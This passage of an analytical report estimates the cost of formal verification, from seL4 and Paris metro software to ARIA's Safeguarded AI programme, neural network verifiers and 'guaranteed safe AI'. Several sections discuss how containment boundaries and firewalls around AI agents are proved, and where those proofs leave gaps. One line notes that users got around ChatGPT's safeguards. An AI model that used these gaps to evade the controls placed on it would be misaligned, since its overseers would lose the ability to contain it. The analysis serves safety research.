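| Proof alone | 11 | about 38 | 0.6 | unknown | SACEM |

Safeguarded AI is clearly the largest effort only if you count money that ARIA has announced but not yet awarded. The third row uses the £17.7m for theory, infrastructure and interfaces, and the range is wide enough that either programme could be larger.

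The fourth row uses the size of ARIA's cybersecurity teams instead of their budgets. Three to six teams of two to four people, working for 56 weeks, would do between 6 and 26 person-years of work. At most, that is about as much work as seL4 took, divided among up to six products. The £20m would buy 80 to 133 person-years at the usual rates, so ARIA is relying on AI to do work that people did on the older projects.

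The figure for line 14 is the least comparable in the table. It covers only the interactive proof of lemmas about a finished model, while seL4's 11 person-years include finding the invariants and fixing whatever was wrong. Comparing the two directly would make it look as if seL4 took nearly 20 times as much effort as the B-method. SACEM's 38 person-years are an estimate based on the share of validation effort that its makers spent on formal proof.

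SACEM had about 9,000 verified lines of code and seL4 had 7,500. SACEM's engineers did their formal work by hand, and it took more than three times as much effort as seL4's, even when the effort spent on seL4's tools is included.

ARIA's budget is large by the standards of the whole field. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) lists 32 verified systems in use and gives the effort for 24 of them, which totals about 400 person-years. At £150,000 per person-year, ARIA could pay for nearly all of that work. But 250 of those person-years are for Sizewell B alone, for which Woodcock gives a figure of 100, and many of the entries probably leave out the work of building the tools the projects depended on.

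### One team or dozens

The seL4 project put its 25 person-years into one program. Most of ARIA's awards are much smaller. The average theory project received enough to employ about one researcher in its first year (0.6 to 1.1 person-years). A cybersecurity team would put in two to four person-years of human work. Only the infrastructure and interface teams come near the scale of seL4. If ARIA divided the £14.2m equally among the three to six teams it expected to fund, each could pay for 9 to 32 person-years.

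The £18m machine-learning award that ARIA cancelled would have been the exception, paying for 72 to 120 person-years in a single organisation, or three to five times the effort behind seL4. DARPA's newest programme on AI systems, CLARA, is as scattered as ARIA's theory work. Each award is capped at $2m, which pays for 6 to 10 person-years at most.

Concentrating the work in one team matters for a large proof because the parts depend on each other. Klein, Andronick and colleagues recall in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that during the original seL4 verification, a change to less than 5% of the code forced the team to rework 17% of the proof. A team that shares an office and a proof library can handle such rework, but twenty separate grant holders could do so only if someone had already divided the problem into pieces that rarely affect one another.

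Small grants make more sense for theory, because nobody knows in advance which mathematical approach will work and a mathematician doesn't need a large team to try one. But fitting the results together is hard, which is why ARIA wants its theorists to produce a single definition of the programme's languages.

Microsoft Research started Project Everest in 2016 with the French institute INRIA and Carnegie Mellon University. According to Ahman, Bhargavan and colleagues, in *Project Everest*, the goal was to build verified replacements for the software that secures web connections. The institutions all worked towards that goal, whereas ARIA's cybersecurity teams are each supposed to build their own product, though they will share some tools and a red team.

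### An earlier plan for a million lines

Safeguarded AI is small compared with a project proposed two decades ago. In *Verified software*, Hoare and Misra (2005) proposed an international project to verify a million lines of code, which they expected to take 15 years and more than a thousand person-years of skilled work. At today's assumed rates, a thousand person-years would cost £150m to £250m, or about three to four times ARIA's budget.

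The million lines were to come from hundreds of programs, each between a thousand and a hundred thousand lines long. Some would not need a full proof; it would be enough to show that they were free of a particular kind of error, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

Hoare and Misra wanted to spend a small percentage of the effort on theory, a bit less than half on tools and a bit more than half on verifying programs. ARIA divides the £59m similarly. Theory gets 6%, the pilots and cybersecurity get 43%, and tools get 44% if they received the £11.5m that is not accounted for in the published calls.

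The plan assumed higher productivity than anyone had achieved on a kernel. At a little over 500 person-years for a million lines, each person would verify almost 2,000 lines a year. The seL4 team verified about 420 lines per person-year on its first attempt, including the work on tools, and its forecast for a second kernel implies a rate of 1,450. Hoare and Misra were counting on better tools, and some of their programs would have had easier properties to prove.

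The proposal gained some momentum at first. SRI's *Workshop on The Verification Grand Challenge* compares it to the Human Genome Project, which reached a goal that scientists working individually would never have reached. The same notes suggest that verified software would not need massive funding. In *The Verified Software Initiative* (2007), Hoare, Misra and colleagues restated the plan, which would have run until about 2022. They expected a shortage of trained staff to be the main obstacle in the early years. They also worried that universities reward quick conference papers more than the slow work of building tools, and that experience with one program might not carry over to the next.

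By 2009, researchers had begun to collect verified programs in a shared repository. *Verification and Formal Methods* (Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues, 2009) describes the repository and its first projects. But no central programme with its own budget seems to have followed, and nobody seems to have published a final count of the lines of code or the person-years.

Separate projects have since produced more than a million lines anyway, at least nominally. The systems that Huang and colleagues list add up to about 1.6 million lines, even without Quark, a web browser of nearly a million lines with only a small verified core. This total is generous because some of the systems are older than the plan and the line counts can include code that nobody verified. The projects also used many different languages and provers, whereas Hoare and Misra had wanted an integrated set of tools that would work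 on nearly all the programs.

### Predicting the size of a proof

Working out what £59m could verify requires a way to estimate the effort before the proof exists. The seL4 team used its years of detailed records in three studies.

Staples, Kolanski and colleagues, in *Formal specifications better than function points for code sizing*, counted the lines of specification and the lines of code for each operation that the kernel offers. The sizes of the abstract specification and the C code were closely related, with a correlation of 0.92. The team also used the user manual to calculate function points, a standard measure of how much a program does. Their correlation with code size was only 0.19, weak enough to be due to chance. Wilson (2013), in *Formal Specifications Better Than Function Points for Code Sizing*, asks whether better estimates would justify the effort of writing a specification,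 but a verification project has to write one anyway.

Staples, Jeffery and Andronick (2014) found that person-weeks of effort rose in proportion to lines of proof across nine pieces of the seL4 work. Proof size accounted for 91% of the variation in effort. In a separate analysis of 24 individual contributions, the relationship was equally strong, but the effort per line was noticeably different.

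The most important result is that the length of a proof grew with the square of the size of the statement being proved. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) found this in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, which analysed 15,018 lemmas, with about 215,000 lines of proof, from seL4 and two other large software proofs. They measured the size of each statement by the number of separate definitions it depends on, and the length of its proof in lines. If a statement that depends on 100 definitions takes 1,000 lines to prove, one that depends on 200 takes about 4,000.

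Invariants are part of the reason, because the team has to check each one against every operation. Ten operations and ten invariants give 100 combinations to check, and doubling both gives 400.

Together, the three studies suggest how effort depends on the size of a program. Let L be the lines of code, S the size of the specification, P the length of the proof and E the effort. The letters a, b and c stand for fixed numbers:

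- S = a × L
- P = b × S²
- E = c × P, and therefore E = c × b × a² × L²

Doubling the code would therefore quadruple the effort.

### How reliable is the square law?

The researchers found a strong relationship within each project after ignoring any definition that never appears in the proof. They made this correction because engineers often state a lemma in more detail than its proof needs, and without it the correlation is usually much weaker. A planner could not make the same correction exactly, because nobody knows for certain which definitions a proof will use until it exists. Klein and colleagues think an engineer with experience of the subject could make a good guess.

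The number b also varies widely from project to project, so a planner cannot apply seL4's value to a different kind of program. A broader analysis cited by Klein and colleagues found the square law in only about 50 of some 200 entries in a public archive of proofs. The law fitted best for software verification, which is some reassurance.

Combining the studies adds more uncertainty. The size of a lemma's statement differs from the number of lines in a system's specification, and the researchers have not shown how closely the two are related. Their conclusions about labour and code size also come almost entirely from seL4.

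Figures that Heiser published on the blog microkerneldude allow a rough check of the square law. seL4's specification is 2.9 times as long as that of SeKVM, another system verified with interactive proof. The square law predicts that seL4's proof should be 8.3 times as long, and it is 6.9 times as long. But CertiKOS, another verified kernel, has a proof four times as long as SeKVM's despite a slightly shorter specification. With so few systems to compare, the square law is a plausible reason to expect disproportionately long proofs for large programs, but it is a poor way to estimate the cost of verifying any particular one.

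Heiser uses a sorting program to show why code size alone is an even worse guide to proof effort. Proving that the output is in order is fairly easy. It takes more work to prove that the output also contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times, even though the code is the same.

Proof effort can vary widely even between small programs of similar size. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) reports a 366-line proof for a 50-line program and a 1,167-line proof for a 55-line one. In a different set of proofs, analysed in *AutoSpec* (2026), the largest 10% of theorems took almost half of the proof steps. Many of these theorems involved loops, recursion or invariants. A programme that extrapolates from a few easy theorems could badly underestimate the total effort.

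### From 8,700 lines to a million

Klein and colleagues forecast that a second kernel like seL4 would take two person-years to develop and six to prove. One can extend this forecast to larger programs by assuming that development effort grows in proportion to the code and trying different growth rates for proof effort. If n is the size of the program divided by seL4's 8,700 lines, the total is 2n + 6nᵖ person-years. The exponent p is 1 if proof effort is proportional to size and 2 if it grows with the square of size. The middle column uses 1.5, an arbitrary value between them.

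| Lines of code | p = 1 | p = 1.5 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,700 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 92 | 257 | 816 |
| 1,000,000 | 920 | 7,600 | 79,500 |

At £200,000 per person-year, a system of 100,000 lines would cost £18m under proportional growth and £163m under the square law. A million lines would cost £184m and £16bn respectively. ARIA's whole budget would pay for two to four of the 100,000-line systems under proportional growth, and less than half of one under the square law.

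£59m would cover a single system of 260,000 to 430,000 lines if effort grows in proportion to code size, or 53,000 to 69,000 lines if it grows with the square of code size (the square law). The low end of each range assumes a person-year costs £250,000, and the high end £150,000. The lower cost buys two-thirds more labour, but under the square law that labour covers only 30% more lines.

Better methods also help less under the square law. For example, the seL4 group designed Cogent, a programming language whose compiler produces C code and a proof that the C matches the original program. The programmer can then prove everything else about the simpler Cogent version. Verifying two file-system operations this way took about 0.7 person-months per 100 lines, compared with 1.65 for seL4. Klein and colleagues put the saving more cautiously at a third to a half, because the file-system proof was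 incomplete. Halving the effort would double the amount of code a team can verify if effort grows in proportion to code size, but would allow only about 40% more under the square law.

The table also leaves out the work of reverifying software when it changes after the first proof. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that adding one feature to seL4, a new way for programs to reply to messages, required about a person-year of reverification. It adds that people using a proof assistant never know how close they are to finishing, because a flaw in one definition can force them to repair every theorem that depends on it.

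### Can modules keep the cost down?

If effort grows with the square of size, dividing a system into parts and verifying each one separately should reduce the total. Suppose a system of size S takes S² units of effort to verify. If engineers split it into k equal parts, each part takes (S/k)² units, and all k together take k × (S/k)² = S²/k. Ten parts would therefore take a tenth of the effort of the undivided system. In the example above, dividing 100,000 lines into parts the size of seL4 would reduce the total from 816 person-years to 92, the same as under proportional growth.

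Heiser, who gives this argument, calls it "vastly over-simplified". The specifications of the parts will almost certainly be longer together than the specification of the whole, because each must describe what its part requires from neighbouring parts. Someone also has to prove that the parts work together.

The effort needed to verify these connections depends on how many there are. Suppose a million-line system has 115 parts the size of seL4, and each connection takes half a person-year to verify. If every part connects to four others, there are 230 connections, which add 115 person-years to the original 920. If every part connects to every other, there are 6,555 connections, which add almost 3,300 person-years. Modular design therefore keeps total effort roughly proportional to the system's size only if the number of connections per part stays small as the system grows.

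seL4 can help with this because it stops programs from interfering with each other's memory. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) describes LionsOS, an operating system designed around the idea. Each component has a narrow interface and a simple specification, and the kernel enforces the boundaries, so engineers should be able to verify one component without studying the internals of the rest.

The kernel can't be divided up in the same way because its parts depend too much on one another. Its designers put that complexity in one place so that the software above it could be simpler. The choice of target therefore matters a great deal for a programme like ARIA's. The cost of a network controller built on verified parts may grow roughly in proportion to its size, but the cost of a new kernel with many features probably will not.

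The Paris railways offer some evidence that modular software can avoid the square law. The Roissy shuttle had 84% more code than line 14 but only 57% more lemmas. If lemmas had grown with the square of the code, the shuttle would have had more than three times as many as line 14. Engineers had divided line 14's software into 1,150 components, and most of the lemmas were small and local. But two systems from the same company are a very small sample, and the number of lemmas doesn't measure the effort of writing the models.

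Applying seL4's effort per line to other kinds of software may be a larger source of error than the growth rate. Huang and colleagues list Microsoft's Hyper-V at 105,000 lines and 1.5 person-years, which scales to 14 person-years for a million lines. They list Amazon's s2n, a program for secure connections, at 700 lines and more than three person-years, which scales to over 4,000 person-years for a million lines. The teams proved different properties, and the line counts probably include different amounts of unverified code. The effort needed to repeat seL4 is a reasonable starting point for estimating another small, tightly connected kernel with a full correctness proof. Ordinary application code with simpler properties should take less effort per line, while cryptographic code like s2n can take more.

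## What would have to be proved about AI, and how far can it be proved today?

Engineers can prove useful properties of the ordinary software around an AI model, and narrow properties of small neural networks. They can also prove that a neural network keeps a machine stable, if the machine is simple enough to describe its state with about six numbers. Nobody can prove that a general-purpose assistant will not cause serious harm, because nobody has managed to write that claim as a specification.

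What more funding could achieve depends on what is missing. If a known method only needs more people or computers, the person-years required give a rough price. If the method or the specification does not exist yet, the money pays for research that may fail, and no price estimate is reliable. The seL4 team's list of theorems with "sorry" in place of the proofs suggests a practical test. The main constraint is labour if engineers could draw up such a list today, but a new idea is needed if they cannot state the theorem or know no way to prove it at the necessary size.

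### Why seL4 and the Paris trains were favourable cases

seL4 was small, and line 14's software consisted of small parts. Both teams also wrote their software in order to prove it. seL4's design avoided most situations in which two things happen at once, and line 14's code came from a model that the engineers had proved. The proofs could therefore follow the designers' own reasoning. Before anyone proved that deleting an object in seL4 was safe, the designers already had an argument for it.

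The systems were discrete, too. A program either holds a capability or does not, and a block of track is either occupied or free. Trains move continuously, but the engineers could allow a margin for error in a train's position. And the requirements were stable enough for line 14 to run the first version of its software for at least ten years.

A trained network has no abstract model to refine into its weights and no designer's argument for a proof to follow. Its developers choose the architecture and the training data, but training sets the weights, and usually nobody can explain why a particular weight has the value it does. Retraining can change every weight, which makes a proof about the old version useless for the new one.

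*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) raises a more basic problem. Formal methods need an exact definition of correctness, and if people had one, they "probably would not need a neural network anymore". This is a good argument against complete specifications but a weaker one against partial specifications. For example, nobody can define a picture of a cat in terms of pixels, but anyone can state that changing one pixel should not change the network's classification from cat to dog.

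### Ordinary software around the model

Much of what people want from a secure AI system does not depend on the neural network. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), formal verification could establish that an agent can operate only within approved systems, that sensitive processes stay isolated, that access controls govern what each process can read or write, and that limits on copying data out are effective. Engineers can specify all of these properties in the same terms as seL4's integrity and confidentiality.

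A newer application is a firewall that checks every action an AI agent proposes. Suppose an agent that can read files and send messages must not send anything outside the company once it has read a secret file. When the agent reads a secret file, the firewall sets a flag that nothing clears, and it blocks outside messages while the flag is set.

To prove that this works, engineers show that the flag is set whenever the agent has read a secret file. This is true at the start, when the agent has read nothing. No later action can make it false, because the only action that could, reading a secret file, also sets the flag. It therefore stays true after any number of actions. *Tether* (2026) describes a system that proves policies this way in Lean, with a language model writing the proofs. If a policy is wrong, the developers look for a sequence of actions that breaks it.

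This is seL4's invariant method on a much smaller scale. *Containment Verification* (2026) demonstrates a similar boundary around PocketFlow, a framework for building agents, whose interface has only four kinds of action. The proof has gaps familiar from seL4. It assumes that every outside effect passes through the boundary, and it covers an abstract state machine instead of the Python program that runs. A proof could also pass all the paper's checks with part of its safety condition empty, which would leave the running system with no protection. The Dafny absolute-value function that always returns 0 is a simpler case of the same problem.

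The limited vocabulary of formal policy languages is a tougher problem. A firewall can block files labelled "secret", but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that an instruction such as "do not share sensitive data" depends on context in a way these languages cannot express. Some person or model has to decide which files are sensitive, and if a label is wrong, the system can share a sensitive file even though the proof is correct. Precise policies also take work to write. *NOMOS* (2026), which presents a tool for turning written policies into checks on an agent's actions, describes a competing system that offers a stronger guarantee but needs a formal contract for every policy.

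The largest verified systems in this category are still conventional software. seL4 has about 10,000 lines with a full correctness proof, and Hyper-V has 105,000 lines with proofs of more limited properties. The software that runs a large model also includes drivers, schedulers and networking code, and nobody appears to have verified all of it together.

Labour is the main constraint on this target. A competent team could write out the theorems for an isolation layer or an agent firewall now. The lessons of seL4 and the B-method apply almost unchanged, including the advice to keep components small with few connections between them. The estimates of six to eight person-years for a second kernel are a reasonable starting point for estimating the work on such a component.

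### Small changes to a network's input

The property of neural networks that researchers have studied most is local robustness. If the network classifies an image x correctly, every image close to x should get the same label:

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at each position i, label(x′) = label(x)

Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so ε = 2/255 allows each value to change by up to two steps in either direction, which is hard to see. Testing every such image is impossible in practice, because a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each has five possible settings, the number of images has more than 2,000 digits.

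Verifiers instead calculate a range for each layer's output that covers all the inputs at once. An example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, shows how this can fail. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. The next two layers compute:

- y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂
- z = y₁ + y₂

Both y₁ and y₂ lie between −2 and 2, so adding the ranges puts z between −4 and 4. But x₂ cancels out, so z = 2x₁ and its true range is −2 to 2. If the specification requires z to stay below 3, the network satisfies it, but adding the ranges cannot prove that.

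Better methods preserve such cancellations by expressing each layer's limits as formulas in the original inputs. They can still lose precision at ReLU, a common function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If a neuron's input could have either sign, the verifier encloses the function between two straight lines, which loosens the limits. When the result is too loose, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, one for each sign, and recalculates the limits. With 50 undecided neurons, there can be up to 2⁵⁰ cases, or about a quadrillion.

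Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every network. One set of test problems illustrates the reason by encoding logic puzzles with up to 100 true-or-false variables as networks, so that verifying a network amounts to solving its puzzle.

### How large are the networks?

The annual competition for neural network verifiers gives the best picture of the current scale. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) reports that the networks and specifications grew every year from 2020 to 2022. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 sets of problems in that year's main track. The 2026 main track had 24.

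The latest results come from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. For each question, a tool had to prove a property or find a counterexample within a time limit. The winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, answered 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A simple tool that the organisers included as a baseline answered 1,551.

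| Type of network | Parameters | Inputs | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance adviser for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | Advice is right in specified encounters |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Label survives a change of 1/255 |
| Power-flow predictors | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | Prediction nearly satisfies the grid's limits |
| Classifier for small photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Label survives a small change |
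| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | Label survives changes to one pixel or more |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to what a tool has proved about it. The 18 questions about VGG-16 cover changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. alpha-beta-CROWN's total score shows that it answered some of them, but it may have answered only the easiest.

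The transformers are more informative because language models have the same basic architecture. To make verification easier, the designers limited the transformers to two or three layers and replaced one standard component. These transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. None of the benchmarks Ladner and colleagues describe is a language model that writes text.

Developers built another set of image classifiers using certified training, which makes a network's limits easier to prove but can reduce its accuracy. With changes of up to 2/255, one network classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and the verifier could prove that 66.0% were both correct and robust. With changes of up to 8/255, the figures for a network of the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%.

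More computing would only partly close these gaps. In the 2/255 case, the verifier ran out of time on 6.6% of the images, after 1,000 seconds each. Even if it could prove all of those robust, about 11 percentage points of the 17.5-point gap would remain, because a small change to the remaining images does alter the answer.

Memory also restricts what can be proved. Vorobyov and Ilyushin halved the peak memory for a test network with about a billion weights by splitting the calculation between two processors. On networks with several layers, the same technique gave limits that were off by as much as 792, far too loose to be of much use. A second technique kept the limits exact but reduced peak memory by only 34–39%.

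The tools are also less trustworthy than seL4's proof checker. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to support a claimed counterexample. alpha-beta-CROWN had one such failure, but the tool in fourth place had 94. Rounding is another source of error, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the network runs on rounded numbers. The organisers want to eventually require a separately checkable proof for each positive result, which would bring the field closer to seL4's practice.

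Relatively little of the work on seL4 and the B-method carries over to AI verification. A robustness property does have the same form as the assertions SACEM's engineers wrote for each procedure, with a condition on the input and a requirement on the output. But refinement does not apply, and certified training is the nearest equivalent to writing software so that it can be proved correct.

For networks with up to a few million parameters, the remaining obstacles are mostly computing power and engineering. Programming labour is becoming less of a problem. Two people at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build the competition's runner-up in two months, and their tool answered 98% as many questions as the winner. Verifying large language models requires a new idea, because they are many thousands of times larger than the transformers in the competition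 and no known method gives useful limits at that size. There is also no agreed definition of a small change to a sentence, a gap that DARPA's AIQ programme is trying to fill.

### A physical system with a neural controller

A controller has to keep a system safe over time, so a proof about a single output is not enough. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the usual approach as combining a proof rule with a certificate. The rule lists conditions that guarantee the property being proved, and the certificate is a function that meets them.

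Suppose a drone can move along a straight line and should hover over one spot. Let x be its distance from the spot in metres, and let u(x) be how far the network moves it back each second. With V(x) = x² as the certificate, the rule for stability requires V to be zero at the spot, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step:

V(x − u(x)) < V(x) for every x in the region except 0

If a verifier can prove that the network always moves the drone back by between 20% and 80% of its distance x from the target in each one-second step, at most 0.8x remains after a step, and V = x² falls to no more than 0.64x². A drone that starts 10 metres away must then be within 1.1 metres after ten seconds, whatever the network does within those limits.

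For a more complicated system, engineers can train a second network on simulated runs to serve as V. A checker then searches for states where V does not fall. If it finds one, the engineers add that state to the training data, retrain the network and check again. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) emphasises that a learned certificate guarantees nothing until it passes this check.

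The overview also covers a less demanding, statistical check. If 10,000 randomly chosen flights all end safely, the failure rate is below 0.03%, with 95% confidence. But this bound applies only to flights chosen in the same way, and it gives little information about the worst case.

Learned certificates already work well for computer chips. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) tested them on 194 problems about standard hardware designs. For any time limit under five hours, the method solved on average 60% more problems than ABC, an academic tool, and 11% more than the leading commercial tool. However, the neural network was part of the proof, not of the conventional systems being verified. Chips are also discrete and their designs are known exactly, so they have more in common with seL4 than with a power grid.

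Physical systems are harder, and the 2026 competition's examples were small. One set of problems covers safety certificates for nine standard control tasks. Two to six numbers describe the state of each system, and the networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The properties must hold throughout a region of possible states, which is more demanding than robustness around a few sample images. Another set covers the stability of a simplified quadrotor drone, with six inputs and a network of 275 parameters. To make the problem easier, its designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network that approximates them, so any proof applies to the approximation.

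The size of the state matters because a verifier may have to divide the region into many pieces. Dividing each of six numbers into 100 intervals produces a trillion boxes, and doing the same with 20 numbers produces 10⁴⁰. Verifiers can often handle many boxes at once, but a power grid has far more than 20 quantities that matter. The power-flow problems in the competition have up to 402 inputs, but they involve checking whether a single prediction nearly satisfies the grid's limits, not whether the grid stays stable from one moment to the next.

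*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) adds that most methods for learned certificates assume complete knowledge of the system. This assumption matters for the drone if the wind can push it another half metre each second. Its distance after a step may then be as much as 0.8x + 0.5, which is less than x only if x is more than 2.5, so engineers can guarantee only that the drone settles within about 2.5 metres. If they leave out the wind, their original proof is still valid, but only for a drone in still air.

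Some of the experience from seL4 applies here. The invariants in seL4's proof have a continuous counterpart called a barrier certificate, a function that separates every state the system can reach from the unsafe ones. Modular proof also carries over to some extent. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) trains a controller for each of several simple tasks, with a certificate that bounds its chance of failure, and then combines the controllers. If a journey has three stages and each fails at most 1% of the time, the whole journey fails at most 3% of the time.

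Engineers might avoid much of the difficulty by using an approach from the Paris railways. SACEM's engineers proved properties of the software that applied the brakes when the driver went too fast, without proving anything about the driver. The backup controller in ARIA's original plan would serve the same purpose for a neural network, though engineers would still need a reliable model of how the system moves.

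Labour is therefore the main constraint when engineers understand the physics of a vehicle or machine and can build a safe backup for it. Small direct proofs are also becoming routine enough to teach. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, shows control engineers how to express stability and safety problems for the verifier. Proving directly that a large network keeps a national grid stable needs a method that can handle far more variables, and nobody can say what finding one would cost.

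### "This assistant will not cause serious harm"

The last target has no specification, and the nearest proofs are about something much narrower. One set of problems in the competition concerns small classifiers that could screen messages to a chatbot. For example, one detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, because European law requires chatbots to answer honestly.

The designers generated rewordings of each sentence, converted them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around those lists. The verifier has to prove that a network with about 4,000 parameters gives the right answer everywhere in the box. But a new rewording may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the much larger language model that converts sentences into numbers, or what the chatbot replies.

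The most ambitious plan for going further is "guaranteed safe AI". Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the case for it. Both of ARIA's programme directors, Dalrymple and Ammann, are among the 17 authors. The argument has four premises:

1. Highly capable AI needs safety guarantees at least as strong as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, and testing cannot provide them.
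2. People can build a world model that predicts the relevant effects of what the AI does.
3. They can write a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable.
4. A verifier can prove that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or can at least put a reliable upper limit on the probability that it does not.

If all four are true, society could set a maximum acceptable risk and require developers to prove that they meet it.

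The first premise has good support. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later helped cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the need for theory, but bridge engineers reduced failures without formal proofs about everything that might happen to a bridge. The other three premises are more controversial.

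### Can people model the world well enough?

Critics have long argued that no world model can be exact. The basic reason, according to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), is that any system has limited computing power for working out a model from what it observes. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who objects that a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

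The objection about physics is the weaker one. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are accurate in the conditions where AI systems operate. They concede that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. The difficulty is mostly that we lack ordinary knowledge about biology, people and institutions.

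Their first answer to the broader objection is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe over n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is sound, but the guarantee can be very weak. If ε is one in a thousand, a thousand steps reduce the guaranteed probability to 37%. Keeping it at 99.9% over the same thousand steps requires an ε of about one in a million, and nobody knows how to establish that for a model of society.

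Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI capable of carrying out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But people cannot check a model that exists only inside a network. They acknowledge that a model of human behaviour may have to give up either accuracy or clarity, and suggest allowing for a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting one. For example, a user might follow an AI assistant's advice, ignore it or do the opposite. A wider set makes the model easier to defend but makes safety harder to prove, because almost any advice could lead some possible user to cause harm.

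Finally, they reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. That is a good reason to prefer explicit models, but someone still has to build one.

### Can people define harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is hard to define. Specifying that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm depends on the person and the circumstances. A specification could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but nobody can reliably read beliefs from a network. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

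A measurable substitute may fail once a powerful system optimises for it. For example, if the specification counts hospital admissions within a week of the advice, a system could satisfy it by recommending whatever delays an admission until the eighth day.

The paper offers several replies. One is that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. Another is that AI can suggest specifications and find cases where two of them conflict. A third is to let neural networks recognise difficult concepts within a logical specification, which would make the specification easier to write but would put another unverified network inside the definition of safety.

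Nobody can define exactly what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but engineers can require that the car does not hit one. The best approach is therefore to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of each part. This works for cars because a collision is a physical event with a fairly clear definition. For an assistant that gives advice, what matters is what people later do with the advice, so specifying its behaviour still requires a model of human behaviour.

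Some useful specifications are much simpler. Dalrymple and colleagues propose computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in approved places. Engineers could already write the theorems for at least the software in these devices, so the proposals largely belong with the ordinary software around a model.

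### Could a verifier do the job, and would the proof hold in reality?

Two papers seem to limit what a verifier can certify. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem for systems that act as gatekeepers to AI agents. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no fixed formal system can certify every valid behaviour above a certain level of complexity.

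Neither result rules out a gatekeeper that makes no dangerous mistakes. It can refuse anything that comes without a proof, though it will then also refuse some safe programs. The second paper suggests requiring each case to provide its own certificate. The gatekeeper's practical value depends on how much useful work it would reject, which the theorems do not establish. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do much of the work of finding proofs, while a checker of a few hundred lines of code inspects the results.

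The gap between model and reality is more serious. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest claim for the approach, that even a superintelligent AI "can't do what is provably impossible". That is true within the mathematical model, but *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that a proof also depends on the deployed system matching the model. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of the hardware. To address this gap, Tegmark and Omohundro propose building up from simple sensors, memory and processors, each with its own proof based on physics. This would close many known gaps, but each new proof would depend on another model.

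*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) describes two ways to narrow the gap between model and reality: engineers can make the model more realistic, or they can make reality behave more like the model, for example by adding safety margins. A driverless metro benefits from the second approach because it runs on its own closed track. Ammann also wants monitors that compare what happens with what the model predicted and raise an alarm when the two diverge. These measures suit a factory or a railway, but nobody can constrain everything the public might do with a general-purpose assistant.

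At least two ideas are missing for this target: a definition of serious harm that remains sound when a capable system optimises against it, and a model of human behaviour accurate enough to rely on and simple enough to check. Without them, nobody could even state the main theorem in a proof assistant with the placeholder "sorry" in place of the proof, so there is no list of proof obligations from which to estimate person-years. Money can pay people to look for these ideas, but the costs of seL4 and line 14 are no guide to how much they would need.

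## How much of the proof work can AI now do, and at what cost?

AI agents can now write almost all of the proof for ordinary software once people have worked out what to prove. In 2026, two researchers used such agents to verify a kernel about the size of seL4 in 102 days. If AI did 99% of the proof writing on an seL4-sized project with existing tools, the human effort would fall from 13.7 person-years to about 3.7. Nearly all of the remaining work would be design, specification and review.

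### Propose, check, repair

A language model proposes a proof, and a proof checker accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the checker reports the line that failed and what was left to prove, and the model tries again.

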